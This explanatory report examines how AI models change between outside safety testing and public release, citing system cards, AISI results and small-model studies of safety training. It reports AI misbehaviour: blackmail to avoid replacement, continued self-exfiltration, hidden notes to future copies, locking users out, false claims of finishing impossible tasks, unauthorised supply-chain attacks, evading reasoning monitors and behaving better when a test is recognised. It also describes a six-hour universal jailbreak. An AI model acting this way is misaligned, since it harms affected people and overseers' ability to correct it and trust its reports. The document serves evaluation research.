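Reviewing design changes can delay safety fixes, and the MAX is an example. Boeing's fix to MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, was still not in service when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed, nineteen weeks after the Lion Air crash. Even a partial fix, such as limiting MCAS to one activation, might have prevented the second crash if it had arrived sooner. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from review and how much from engineering.

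Many US nuclear plants kept ageing analogue controls for decades, partly because their owners could not be sure whether digital replacements would pass the section 50.59 test. The NRC issued clearer guidance in 2018 so that owners could make more of these replacements without prior approval. Finality can also delay improvements that the regulator wants, because the NRC can impose a change on a certified design only for one of its listed reasons.

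However, a change meant to improve safety can make something else worse. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall. Westinghouse strengthened its shield building against aircraft impact, but the NRC staff then found that the company had not shown the building could withstand ordinary loads. When the FAA reviewed the repaired MCAS in 2019 and 2020, simulator tests revealed a possible failure in the flight computers that Boeing had not dealt with. If safety improvements had been exempt from review, all three changes could have gone ahead without it.

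A regulator can also protect people while it reviews a fix. The FAA can order airlines to inspect aircraft, change procedures or stop flying. After the Lion Air crash, it only revised a procedure. If it had grounded the MAX then, a slow review of the new software would have cost airlines and Boeing a great deal of money, but passengers would not have been flying on the plane in the meantime.

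## How have AI models differed between outside testing and release?

Released AI models have differed from the versions outsiders tested in their weights, their safeguards and the computing power they could use for each answer. OpenAI's released o3 scored much lower on a reasoning benchmark than the preview an outside group had tested. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, got stronger hacking results from a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview than from the first. Anthropic says it largely fixed a serious fault in Claude Opus 4 after outsiders had tested an early version.

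There is no official record of late changes to AI models, so the evidence comes mainly from system cards and evaluators' own posts.

### What can change in the last weeks?

Further training can raise or lower a model's capabilities or change its behaviour, and the effect can vary by subject. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company tested several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots. Some did better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others did better on hacking or autonomous work.

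Training meant to make only a minor change can also change a model's test score. Suppose a program grades a 100-question test and accepts only single-letter answers. A model that answers 80 questions correctly, but writes 15 of those answers as full sentences, scores 65. After some training in following format instructions, it could score 80 without learning anything new about the subject.

Safeguards affect what users can get out of a model more than what it is able to do. Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests on its own, and to 98.76% with the extra safeguards Anthropic released it under. The overall gain is small, but those safeguards blocked every harmful response to the biology prompts. If a developer loosens a filter, perhaps because it keeps blocking chemistry students' questions, users can get more harmful responses.

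A safeguard can also weaken without being changed, because its strength depends on the model it guards. OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade those monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when OpenAI had told them to try.

Standing instructions change how a model behaves and tools extend what it can do, even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were doing something egregiously wrong, gave it a command line and told it something like "take initiative". The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. An evaluator testing the same weights in an ordinary chat window would have had little chance of seeing this.

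OpenAI made a change of this kind with its reasoning model o1. Companies building on o1 could attach their own instructions to every user's prompt, which they could not do with o1-preview or o1-mini. OpenAI recognised that this might let the companies get around the safeguards, so it trained o1 to put OpenAI's instructions above theirs.

A model's reasoning budget is the amount of work it may do before it answers, and a larger budget usually makes it more capable. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more computing power on each answer by working in parallel. On a biochemistry test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.4 scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. The setting added about seven points, compared with just over one from the new generation of model.

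Evaluators also have limited budgets. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it capped each attempt at a short hacking task at 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at the cap, so a user who paid for more tokens could get better results than AISI did from the same model. AISI later reported that raising such caps also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

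Finally, a developer can compress a model to serve it more cheaply. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 at 4 bits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.81 is rounded to 0.87. This rounding tends to lower capability, often only slightly at 8 bits and more noticeably at 4 or below, and it can change behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

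Outsiders can't easily tell compression from other changes. When o1 came out in December 2024, the analyst Dylan Patel saw that it did worse than o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks. In an exchange quoted in thezvi's blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Patel suspected heavy quantisation or a shorter thinking time. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, said instead that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the version it released.

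### Which version of o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on a version of o1 that it did not release. The relevant passage of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, as first published on 5 December 2024, did not disclose this. It described the results as covering "the full family of o1 models" and warned that the production model's scores might vary slightly.

On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added a section that named two checkpoints and divided the tests between them:

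- **The near-final checkpoint.** Outside testers tried to get harmful behaviour out of this version. OpenAI also used it for its Preparedness evaluations, which measure dangerous capabilities such as hacking and help with weapons.
- **The 5 December release.** OpenAI used this version for its tests of refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), factual errors, bias, written reasoning and performance in different languages.

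OpenAI's policy at the time did not allow it to release a model that it rated above "medium" risk with safeguards in place. OpenAI based its rating on the tests of the earlier version.

OpenAI argued that the results still applied because the base model was the same and the late training was "incremental" work that made o1 better at following formats and instructions. This is plausible, since such training is unlikely to teach a model much virology. But an unchanged base model is weak evidence by itself, because o1 got its reasoning ability from training after the base model. The argument therefore holds only if the late training was small, and in that section OpenAI gives no side-by-side scores for the two versions.

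Better instruction-following could also help a model finish a long hacking task. Roon thought the released version should be better than the checkpoint. If he was right, OpenAI based its risk rating on the weaker version.

On 17 December, OpenAI launched an improved o1 and said that the card did not cover it. A day later, the British and American safety institutes published their joint evaluation of o1. They had tested what OpenAI calls "a version of the o1 model" before o1's release. By the time the public saw these first independent government results, users already had a newer model.

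OpenAI rechecked more with its next reasoning model, o3-mini. The *o3-mini System Card* again lists a near-final checkpoint and a launched one, but only the recommendations from red teaming (attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour) and the results of two persuasion tests with human participants come from the near-final one. OpenAI ran everything else on the launched version. This seems sensible because tests that need people are slow to repeat, but it means that the results that depend most on human ingenuity come from the older checkpoint.

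### What happened after Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside Anthropic.

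Anthropic had seen much of this in its own tests and believed most of it happened because the snapshot was far too obedient to harmful standing instructions. Early candidate models would readily plan terrorist attacks if told to. Most of Apollo's tests instructed the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", so an over-obedient model would do badly on them. Anthropic then put the model through several more rounds of training and, as part of the fix, restored a relevant dataset it had accidentally left out.

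Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and judged that it had largely fixed the fault. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and relied instead on its own automated audit, which included similar scenarios. From that audit, it concluded that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

That conclusion is reasonable, since Anthropic had a specific explanation for the problem, a fix that matched it and a test of the result. But Anthropic designed the test itself and wanted to release the model, and it said the obedience problem did not explain everything Apollo saw. Rerunning Apollo's tests on the final model would have provided much stronger evidence.

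Some behaviour also remained after the extra training. If the final model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's control, it would generally continue. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added a specific remedy only very late. In another scenario, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. Anthropic had designed that scenario so that the model's only alternative was to accept replacement, and found such behaviour rare elsewhere.

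Anthropic was more cautious about changes between snapshots when it tested for dangerous capabilities. It generally repeated every test on every snapshot, and its report to the company's leaders included every snapshot's scores. Suppose one snapshot scores 70 on biology and 40 on hacking, and another scores 60 and 55. A cautious reader would plan for a model that scores 70 and 55, although no snapshot achieved both. Combining the highest scores may overstate what the released model can do, but it makes a late gain in one subject less likely to surprise the company.

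### Who tested the final version of GPT-5.5?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, published on 23 April 2026, identifies the versions more clearly than the original o1 card did. Several outside groups tested something close to the final model, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards.

| Outside evaluator | What it tested | How it related to the release |
|---|---|---|
| **SecureBio**, a nonprofit working on biological risks | Two checkpoints, with biological content filters off | Slightly different from the released model |
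| **CAISI**, the US government's AI testing centre | A launch checkpoint and one with fewer refusals | OpenAI calls the first "representative" |
| **AISI**, on hacking ability | A launch checkpoint and one with fewer refusals | OpenAI calls the first "representative" |
| **AISI**, on safeguards | The cyber safeguards, which OpenAI then updated | AISI could not verify the final configuration |
| **Apollo Research** | A checkpoint of the final model, compared with an earlier one | OpenAI calls it "representative" |

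The card does not define "representative". It could mean identical weights, or weights that OpenAI considers close enough.

SecureBio finished its tests on 9 April, two weeks before the card came out. It planned to repeat them on the released model and report any differences as needed. The Claude Opus 4 card mentions no such follow-up, though in both cases the model was released before any repeat testing.

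Apollo gave the model a programming task that was impossible to complete, and in 29% of samples the model falsely claimed to have completed it, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo's later access let it test a checkpoint of the final model, so OpenAI could not easily attribute the result to an early fault that it had since fixed.

When AISI tested the safeguards, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. This single method drew out forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided, and it also worked in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked.

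OpenAI ran separate campaigns with outside experts, and reports that the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak those experts had found and verified. Blocking known attacks is less evidence of whether a new team with another six hours would find a new one, a question AISI had answered by testing the earlier safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed the change and the failed check in the system card, so the public knew more about the change than the FAA's certification engineers knew about MCAS. But OpenAI released the model without that check.

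### Two scores that fell at release

The clearest measurements of how released models differed from the tested versions come from public benchmarks that outsiders ran on both. In the two best-known examples, the released version did worse, though neither benchmark was a safety test.

#### The o3 preview

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024 it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's normal spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

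OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It scored 41% on the same set of puzzles at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium, o3 returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked those as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%. At the high setting, it answered too few puzzles for a reliable score.

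OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could not use as much computing power, accepted images as well as text, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model directly on that dataset. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, but comparing the two results cannot show how much each one contributed because the changes were made together.

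The December score overstated the performance customers would get from o3, but it was still useful to people worried about dangerous capabilities because it showed what OpenAI could build and run internally four months before releasing o3 to the public.

#### The experimental Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, differed from its tested version in style more than in computing power. Meta's announcement included a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. The score came from what Meta called an experimental chat version, which it had tuned for conversation, and not from the model that people could download.

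LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. It published a sample of the votes and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd. The experimental version had tended to give long, chatty answers full of emojis, so the released model's lower rank reflects voters' preferences more than the model's knowledge.

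LMArena could correct its leaderboard within days because Meta had published the model's weights. When only the developer can run a model, an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to know exactly which version it is testing.

### Why test a model with its safeguards off?

Evaluators turn safeguards off because they can't measure how well a model does a task it refuses. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model refused so often on one set of laboratory tasks that the results were hard to interpret, since a low score could mean either that it lacked the skill or that it had refused to use it. To avoid this problem, CAISI mainly used the launch version and switched to the version with fewer refusals when the launch version would not answer.

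The safeguards may also fail after release if someone finds a jailbreak, as AISI did in six hours, or steals the weights and runs them without filters. And developers give some customers more freedom. OpenAI, for example, lets verified security professionals use hacking abilities that it blocks for everyone else.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's tests as "deliberately permissive", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. This approach has its own danger, as when AI agents in a routine hacking evaluation in 2026 took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation.

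#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after rating it "critical" for hacking, the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the safeguards must cover two separate dangers: malicious people could use the model to attack others, or the model could take unauthorised action by itself.

AISI tested the second danger in simulations and found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks nobody had asked for more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software the victim relies on instead of attacking the victim directly. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous hacking activity, switched off. Astra completed an attack on targets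 outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI built the simulation to give the model an opportunity to attack, and the public version has the classifiers switched on, so 29.2% is not the rate at which the public version attacks strangers. But if the released weights are close to the ones AISI tested, OpenAI is relying on those classifiers to stop something the model is able and sometimes inclined to do. The classifiers also have to recognise the attack from the model's own actions, because there is no malicious request to detect. Measuring how well they do this would require running the same simulation with the classifiers on.

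The figure is more directly relevant to anyone who gets Astra with weaker restrictions. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI would give Astra's full hacking capabilities only to a small group of testers.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI says that Sol had no production safeguards but does not specify Astra's conditions in the comparison, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in safeguards.

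The two tests also used different tasks. OpenAI based its evaluation on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. A model can learn to avoid one kind of overreach and still commit another. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how one of its tests related to training and to the July incident. OpenAI added that observing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI's result, published on 28 September, was an example of the model failing in another setting.

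#### Cases since October 2026

AISI's posts from October 2026 contain no new comparison between a tested checkpoint and its released version. On 23 October the institute published an analysis of its own incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. Three days later it reported on biological models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data before releasing the weights. The method worked, but users could undo it with further training. Users can therefore keep changing an open-weight model after its release, with no evaluator to test the changes.

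### The published cases compared

These cases are not a representative sample. Developers decide which late changes to describe, and evaluators often depend on those developers for access. Large or embarrassing differences are more likely to be reported than small ones. If a developer abandons a model after testing it, there is no released version to compare. Five of the seven rows below concern OpenAI, partly because it has published the checkpoints it tested. The cases show that every kind of change in the table happens, but not how often, or whether released models are usually more or less dangerous than the ones outsiders test.

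| Case | Kind of late change | Direction | Check on the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o1** | Further training | Probably slightly more capable | OpenAI ran some safety tests, but carried over its dangerous-capability results |
| **Claude Opus 4** | Further training, including a restored dataset | Less obedient to harmful instructions | Anthropic ran its own audit, but had no results from Apollo's tests |
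| **GPT-5.5, model** | Small differences from SecureBio's checkpoints | Unknown | SecureBio planned to repeat its tests |
| **GPT-5.5, safeguards** | Several updates after a jailbreak | Intended to be stricter | OpenAI checked known attacks; AISI could not verify the result |
| **o3** | Different model, less computing power, product training | Lower score | ARC Prize repeated its test |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | Different tuning for conversation | Lower rank with voters | LMArena tested the downloadable version |
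| **GPT-6 Astra** | Classifiers off in the test, on for the public | More restricted | No published run of AISI's simulation with the classifiers on |

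## How far do test results carry over to a later checkpoint?

A test result carries over to a later checkpoint if the changes in between were too small to close the gap between that result and the danger level. In experiments on small open models, most of the effect of safety training survived later training, but in one case the rate of unsafe answers still doubled. Much less public evidence exists for the most capable models. AISI compared two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints, but with too few runs to establish whether the newer one was better at AISI's main hacking test.

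### The premise about what changed

Suppose an evaluator finds that version A of a model correctly answers 35% of a set of hard virology questions. The developer then trains the model further and releases version B. The result is evidence about A. To apply it to B, the evaluator must also assume that the extra training did not change the score much.

How far is too far depends on the danger level. Say the developer has decided that a score of 60% would call for stronger safeguards, and the test's own error is about 8 points. The premise then has to rule out a rise of 17 points or more:

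35 (score) + 8 (test error) + 17 (change) = 60 (danger level)

If A had scored 50%, a rise of 2 points would have been enough, and few developers could rule that out.

The premise that test results carry over to a later checkpoint is strong when there is a wide margin between the results and the threshold of concern, and the developer can describe the change and has measured what similar changes did to earlier models. It is weak when the margin is narrow, when the new training targets the skill being measured, or when the evaluator has only the developer's claim that the change was minor. OpenAI relied on this kind of premise when it called o1's late training "incremental".

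The amount of training is a poor guide to the size of its effect. In their position paper *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with roughly a hundred examples, or for under $200 of computing. They argue that a safety evaluation of a published model therefore does not transfer to the versions other people make from it. That conclusion is too strong for an ordinary late checkpoint, because a developer finishing a product is not trying to remove its safeguards. But the fact that a model has had only a little more training is weak evidence that its earlier test results still hold.

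Evidence that a checkpoint has a dangerous ability usually carries over better than evidence that it lacks one. If an earlier checkpoint can break into a network, a later one probably can too, unless the developer has deliberately trained the skill away. But a later checkpoint may have learned how even if the earlier one couldn't do it.

### Do unfinished models score like finished ones?

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 small language models from scratch, with up to 4 billion parameters each. One experiment tested whether a checkpoint from the middle of a long training run could stand in for a model that had completed a shorter run. They compared checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models that had completed runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens. All four models received the same short course of question-and-answer training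 before the maths tests.

| | Language tests | Easiest maths problems, at least one of 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| **20 billion tokens, finished** | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| **20 billion tokens, mid-run** | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| **40 billion tokens, finished** | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| **40 billion tokens, mid-run** | 49.1% | 9.4% |

Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. Qi and colleagues think much of the gap arose because the mid-run checkpoints had missed that final phase. Outside evaluators usually see a commercial model well after this phase, so they are unlikely to face a gap this large.

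The mismatch between the language and maths columns is more worrying. An evaluator who saw only the language scores would have judged the 40-billion-token models equivalent, yet the finished one solved almost twice as many maths problems. Similar scores on one test are therefore weak evidence that two checkpoints will score similarly on another.

Two scores for the same model can even move in opposite directions as training continues. When Qi and colleagues gave a model more rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, its accuracy on a single answer rose until about 8 to 16 rounds, but the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct fell after 4 rounds. The later model was better for someone who asks once but worse for someone who can ask 16 times and check each answer, as a hacker looking for a working exploit often can. An evaluator therefore has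 to decide which kind of user matters before comparing checkpoints.

### Does safety training survive later training?

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from every stage of training for OLMo 3, its family of open models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and another AI model judged whether the answer was unsafe.

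The checkpoints include two main branches from the same base model: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons in writing first. Each branch was trained in three stages, first by imitating example answers, then by learning from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally by reinforcement learning.

| Unsafe answers | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
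| **Base model** | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| **Instruct, after imitation** | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| **Instruct, final** | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| **Think, after imitation** | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| **Think, final** | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Preference training then made both branches less safe, and reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench. Testing Instruct after the first stage would have given an AILuminate rate half that of the final model. The rise on SORRY-Bench, from 3.0% to 3.9%, is small enough to be chance.

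Five of the twelve checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, each with a different goal. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the one trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks, which was higher than the base model's rate. The training data differed too, so the goal may not explain the whole spread. Still, an evaluator who learns only that a developer did more reinforcement learning cannot tell whether the unsafe rate rose or fell.

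Latif and colleagues also found that a model's safety results can change without retraining. Qwen3, another open model family, lets users switch written reasoning on and off. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points at all four sizes they tested.

#### Training an agent to be careful, then helpful

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests whether safety training survives when the next round of training rewards only helpfulness. Plaut used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and a benchmark of 144 tasks in which the model acts through simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the model to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. A safe agent asks for the dose instead of guessing and changing the record.

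Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, with safety and helpfulness each scored from 0 to 3. He measured how much of the safety gain survived, compared with a model trained only to be helpful. Suppose helpfulness training alone gives a safety score of 1.0, safety training alone gives 2.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training gives 2.26. The share that survives is:

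(2.26 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0) = 84%

His actual average was also 84%, with individual results from 64% to 105%. Values above 100% are probably noise. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

Plaut had expected helpfulness training to reduce safety far more than it did, because earlier studies had found that even harmless extra training can weaken a chatbot's refusals. He gives good reasons for caution about his result. It covers one training method and one benchmark, none of the models was close to the state of the art, and he could not rule out that his helpfulness training was simply ineffective. The four models had also been through their developers' safety training, yet they scored poorly for safety before he started, so whatever they had learned about refusing harmful requests in a chat had not carried over to acting carefully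 with tools.

The OLMo result looks more alarming than Plaut's, but the same share of the gain survived in both. On AILuminate, imitation cut the Instruct branch's unsafe rate by 30.6 points, and the final model kept 25.6 points of that reduction, or 84%. The match is a coincidence because the baselines differ. Even with 84% of the safety gain intact, the OLMo model's unsafe rate doubled after imitation. The final rate matters more than the surviving share of the gain to a developer deciding whether to rely on an early test.

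### When the model recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that the test works equally well on both checkpoints. It may not if the model has become better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

The effect on a score depends on which tests the model recognises. A hypothetical model would misbehave in 10% of test scenarios if it recognised none of them as tests, but it never misbehaves when it recognises one. If recognition is spread evenly over the scenarios, the evaluator sees misbehaviour in 9.8% of them at the start of the run and 7.9% at the end. The model seems to have improved slightly, although its conduct outside tests is the same. If the 20.6% of scenarios it recognises at the end include every one in which it would have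 misbehaved, the evaluator sees no misbehaviour.

An early test result may be more informative than a later one, even though the later checkpoint is closer to the released model, because the later model may behave better only when it recognises a test. A fall in bad behaviour between checkpoints is better evidence of real improvement if this evaluation awareness stayed level. One experimental run can't establish how often awareness rises enough to distort results. Researchers also usually detect awareness by reading the model's written reasoning, so they could miss a model that recognises a test without saying so there.

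### What can small open models show about frontier models?

Small open models let researchers run experiments that outsiders can't run on commercial models. Qi and colleagues could train the same model with and without a given stage, and Latif and colleagues could test each published stage of OLMo 3. Experiments like these can disprove a general claim regardless of the model's size. For example, the OLMo checkpoints are a counterexample to the claim that training after the safety stage never makes a model less safe.

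There is no good reason to expect 84% of safety gains to survive in a frontier model, one of the most capable models of the day. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning, mix safety examples into several stages of training, and can repair a problem when they find one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. These differences could make late changes smaller or larger. Qi and colleagues also did not study safety training or tool use, which are central to most outside evaluations.

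Applying a result from a small model to a frontier model requires an assumption about how the two differ, as does applying one from checkpoint A to checkpoint B, but the small and frontier models differ much more. Evaluators can best use the small-model studies to decide what to check for. To measure how much a frontier model has changed, they have to test two of its own checkpoints.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview improve between checkpoints?

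AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the early checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished 6 of 10.

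Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that a rise from 3 successes to 6 reflects a real improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide the 9 successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37), according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. Researchers conventionally look for less than 5%, which would have required the newer checkpoint to succeed in at least 9 of its 10 attempts.

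The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the checkpoints runs from about 12 points worse to 60 points better, so the p-value of 0.37 does not mean that they were equally good. A government checking whether the model became more dangerous cannot rule out a very large improvement in performance.

#### How many attempts would be enough?

Suppose the true success rates really are 30% and 60%. With ten attempts each, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. A common target is 80%. At the usual 5% threshold, a rough formula for the number of attempts per checkpoint is:

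7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

The 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% targets. The brackets contain the random variation at each success rate, divided by the square of the difference between the rates. Fisher's test is stricter than this formula, so it requires about 49 attempts per checkpoint, or 98 in all.

Running 98 attempts may be affordable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists a cost cap of about $80 for earlier tests on this range. If the cap applies to each attempt, the total would be a little under $8,000, though a newer model could cost more to run. When a release is close, time may be a tighter limit than money.

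Counting completed steps would also help, because an attempt that fails at step 31 is very different from one that fails at step 5. The early checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April.

#### Were the conditions the same?

The published test conditions match. Both checkpoints made ten attempts on the same range, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens each time. However, neither post confirms that AISI used the same tools, instructions and agent software (the program through which the model runs commands) for both.

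McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that scores depended on the token budget and on whether the model could submit more than one answer. Newer models usually pulled ahead at large budgets, so two checkpoints could score the same with a small budget and differently with a large one. The researchers recommend comparing models under the same rules over a wide range of budgets, but few published results allow that. Of the 61 sources they reviewed, 42 gave no token limit.

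AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 on the same range also changed. The Decoder reported 2 successes in 10 from AISI's first evaluation, and AISI gave 3 in 10 in May without explaining the difference. AISI may have tested another version, since The Decoder's caption to AISI's chart labels the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber".

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, provides more evidence of improvement. The early checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI did not give the number of early attempts. If there were ten, an exact test combining both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint was probably better at these attacks, but how much better is very uncertain.

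AISI drew a sensible general lesson, that estimates of the best models' abilities can change noticeably without a new model release.

### Safety margins and repeat tests

A developer can strengthen the premise about what changed by testing at regular intervals during training. Suppose a model scores 20, 23, 27, 30 and 34 on a dangerous-capability test at five evenly spaced checkpoints, and the danger level is 50. The largest rise so far is 4 points. If the developer plans one more interval of similar training, it might double that rise to be cautious and add 5 points for test error:

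34 + 8 + 5 = 47

That is below 50, so the last result can reasonably cover the release. With three more intervals without tests, the same method gives 34 + 24 + 5 = 63, so the developer should test again.

When only one checkpoint is available, an evaluator could use the general pace of progress to choose a margin for later improvement. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, task length would grow by about 34% in the two months between a test and release. But this trend compares different models released over time, and a single model might improve much faster during intensive training. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the trend, so the trend is better treated as a minimum.

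The method also needs a test on which the model can still improve. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's shorter hacking suite on every attempt, even with a low token limit. A later checkpoint could be much more capable and get the same score on those tasks.

#### Where sudden changes defeat the margin

On long tasks, a small improvement in skill can produce a jump in success. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 96.3% of the steps completes about 30% of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). Raising the per-step rate to 98.4% doubles that to about 60%. Real attacks have easier and harder steps, and a model can often retry, but a developer who tracks only completed attacks could still see a low, flat success rate for months and then a steep rise. Scoring the individual steps shows the improvement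 earlier.

A model can also change abruptly near the end of training. When Qi and colleagues increased the number of reinforcement learning examples, performance levelled off at around 150,000 to 200,000 examples, then dropped sharply at 350,000 and 400,000. In the final steps of training, the models had begun writing answers too long for their context window, the amount of text they can handle at once. There was no sign of this in the smooth results with fewer examples. The low scores probably understated what the models knew, so an evaluator who saw only those versions could have been falsely reassured.

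A new tool or a larger reasoning budget at release can have the same effect, because the earlier intervals contain no information about it. The developer would have to retest the model with the tool or budget in place.

A margin above the required test score is least useful for safeguards, because an attacker needs only one method that works. A filter might block 99% of known attacks when the requirement is 95%, but a universal jailbreak like the one AISI found for GPT-5.5 can leave it blocking almost nothing within a day.

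## When should outsiders test a model, and what must happen if it changes afterwards?

Outsiders should test a model in depth several weeks before release, then briefly test the version the developer means to release. Most of the access times published by developers and evaluators are too short for the in-depth tests alone. The EU's code of practice and California's law both cover models that change, but they let the developer judge first whether a change is big enough to count.

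### What early and late tests are good for

An evaluator with more time can design tests for the particular model, rerun them and repair the ones that break. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to mistake a fault in the test for one.

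The developer also needs time to fix any faults the tests find. Suppose the deep tests take 20 working days, and retraining the model to remove a fault and checking the repair takes another 15. The evaluators then need their checkpoint seven weeks before release. If they get it two weeks before, they can do half the tests, and the developer can't repair anything without delaying the launch.

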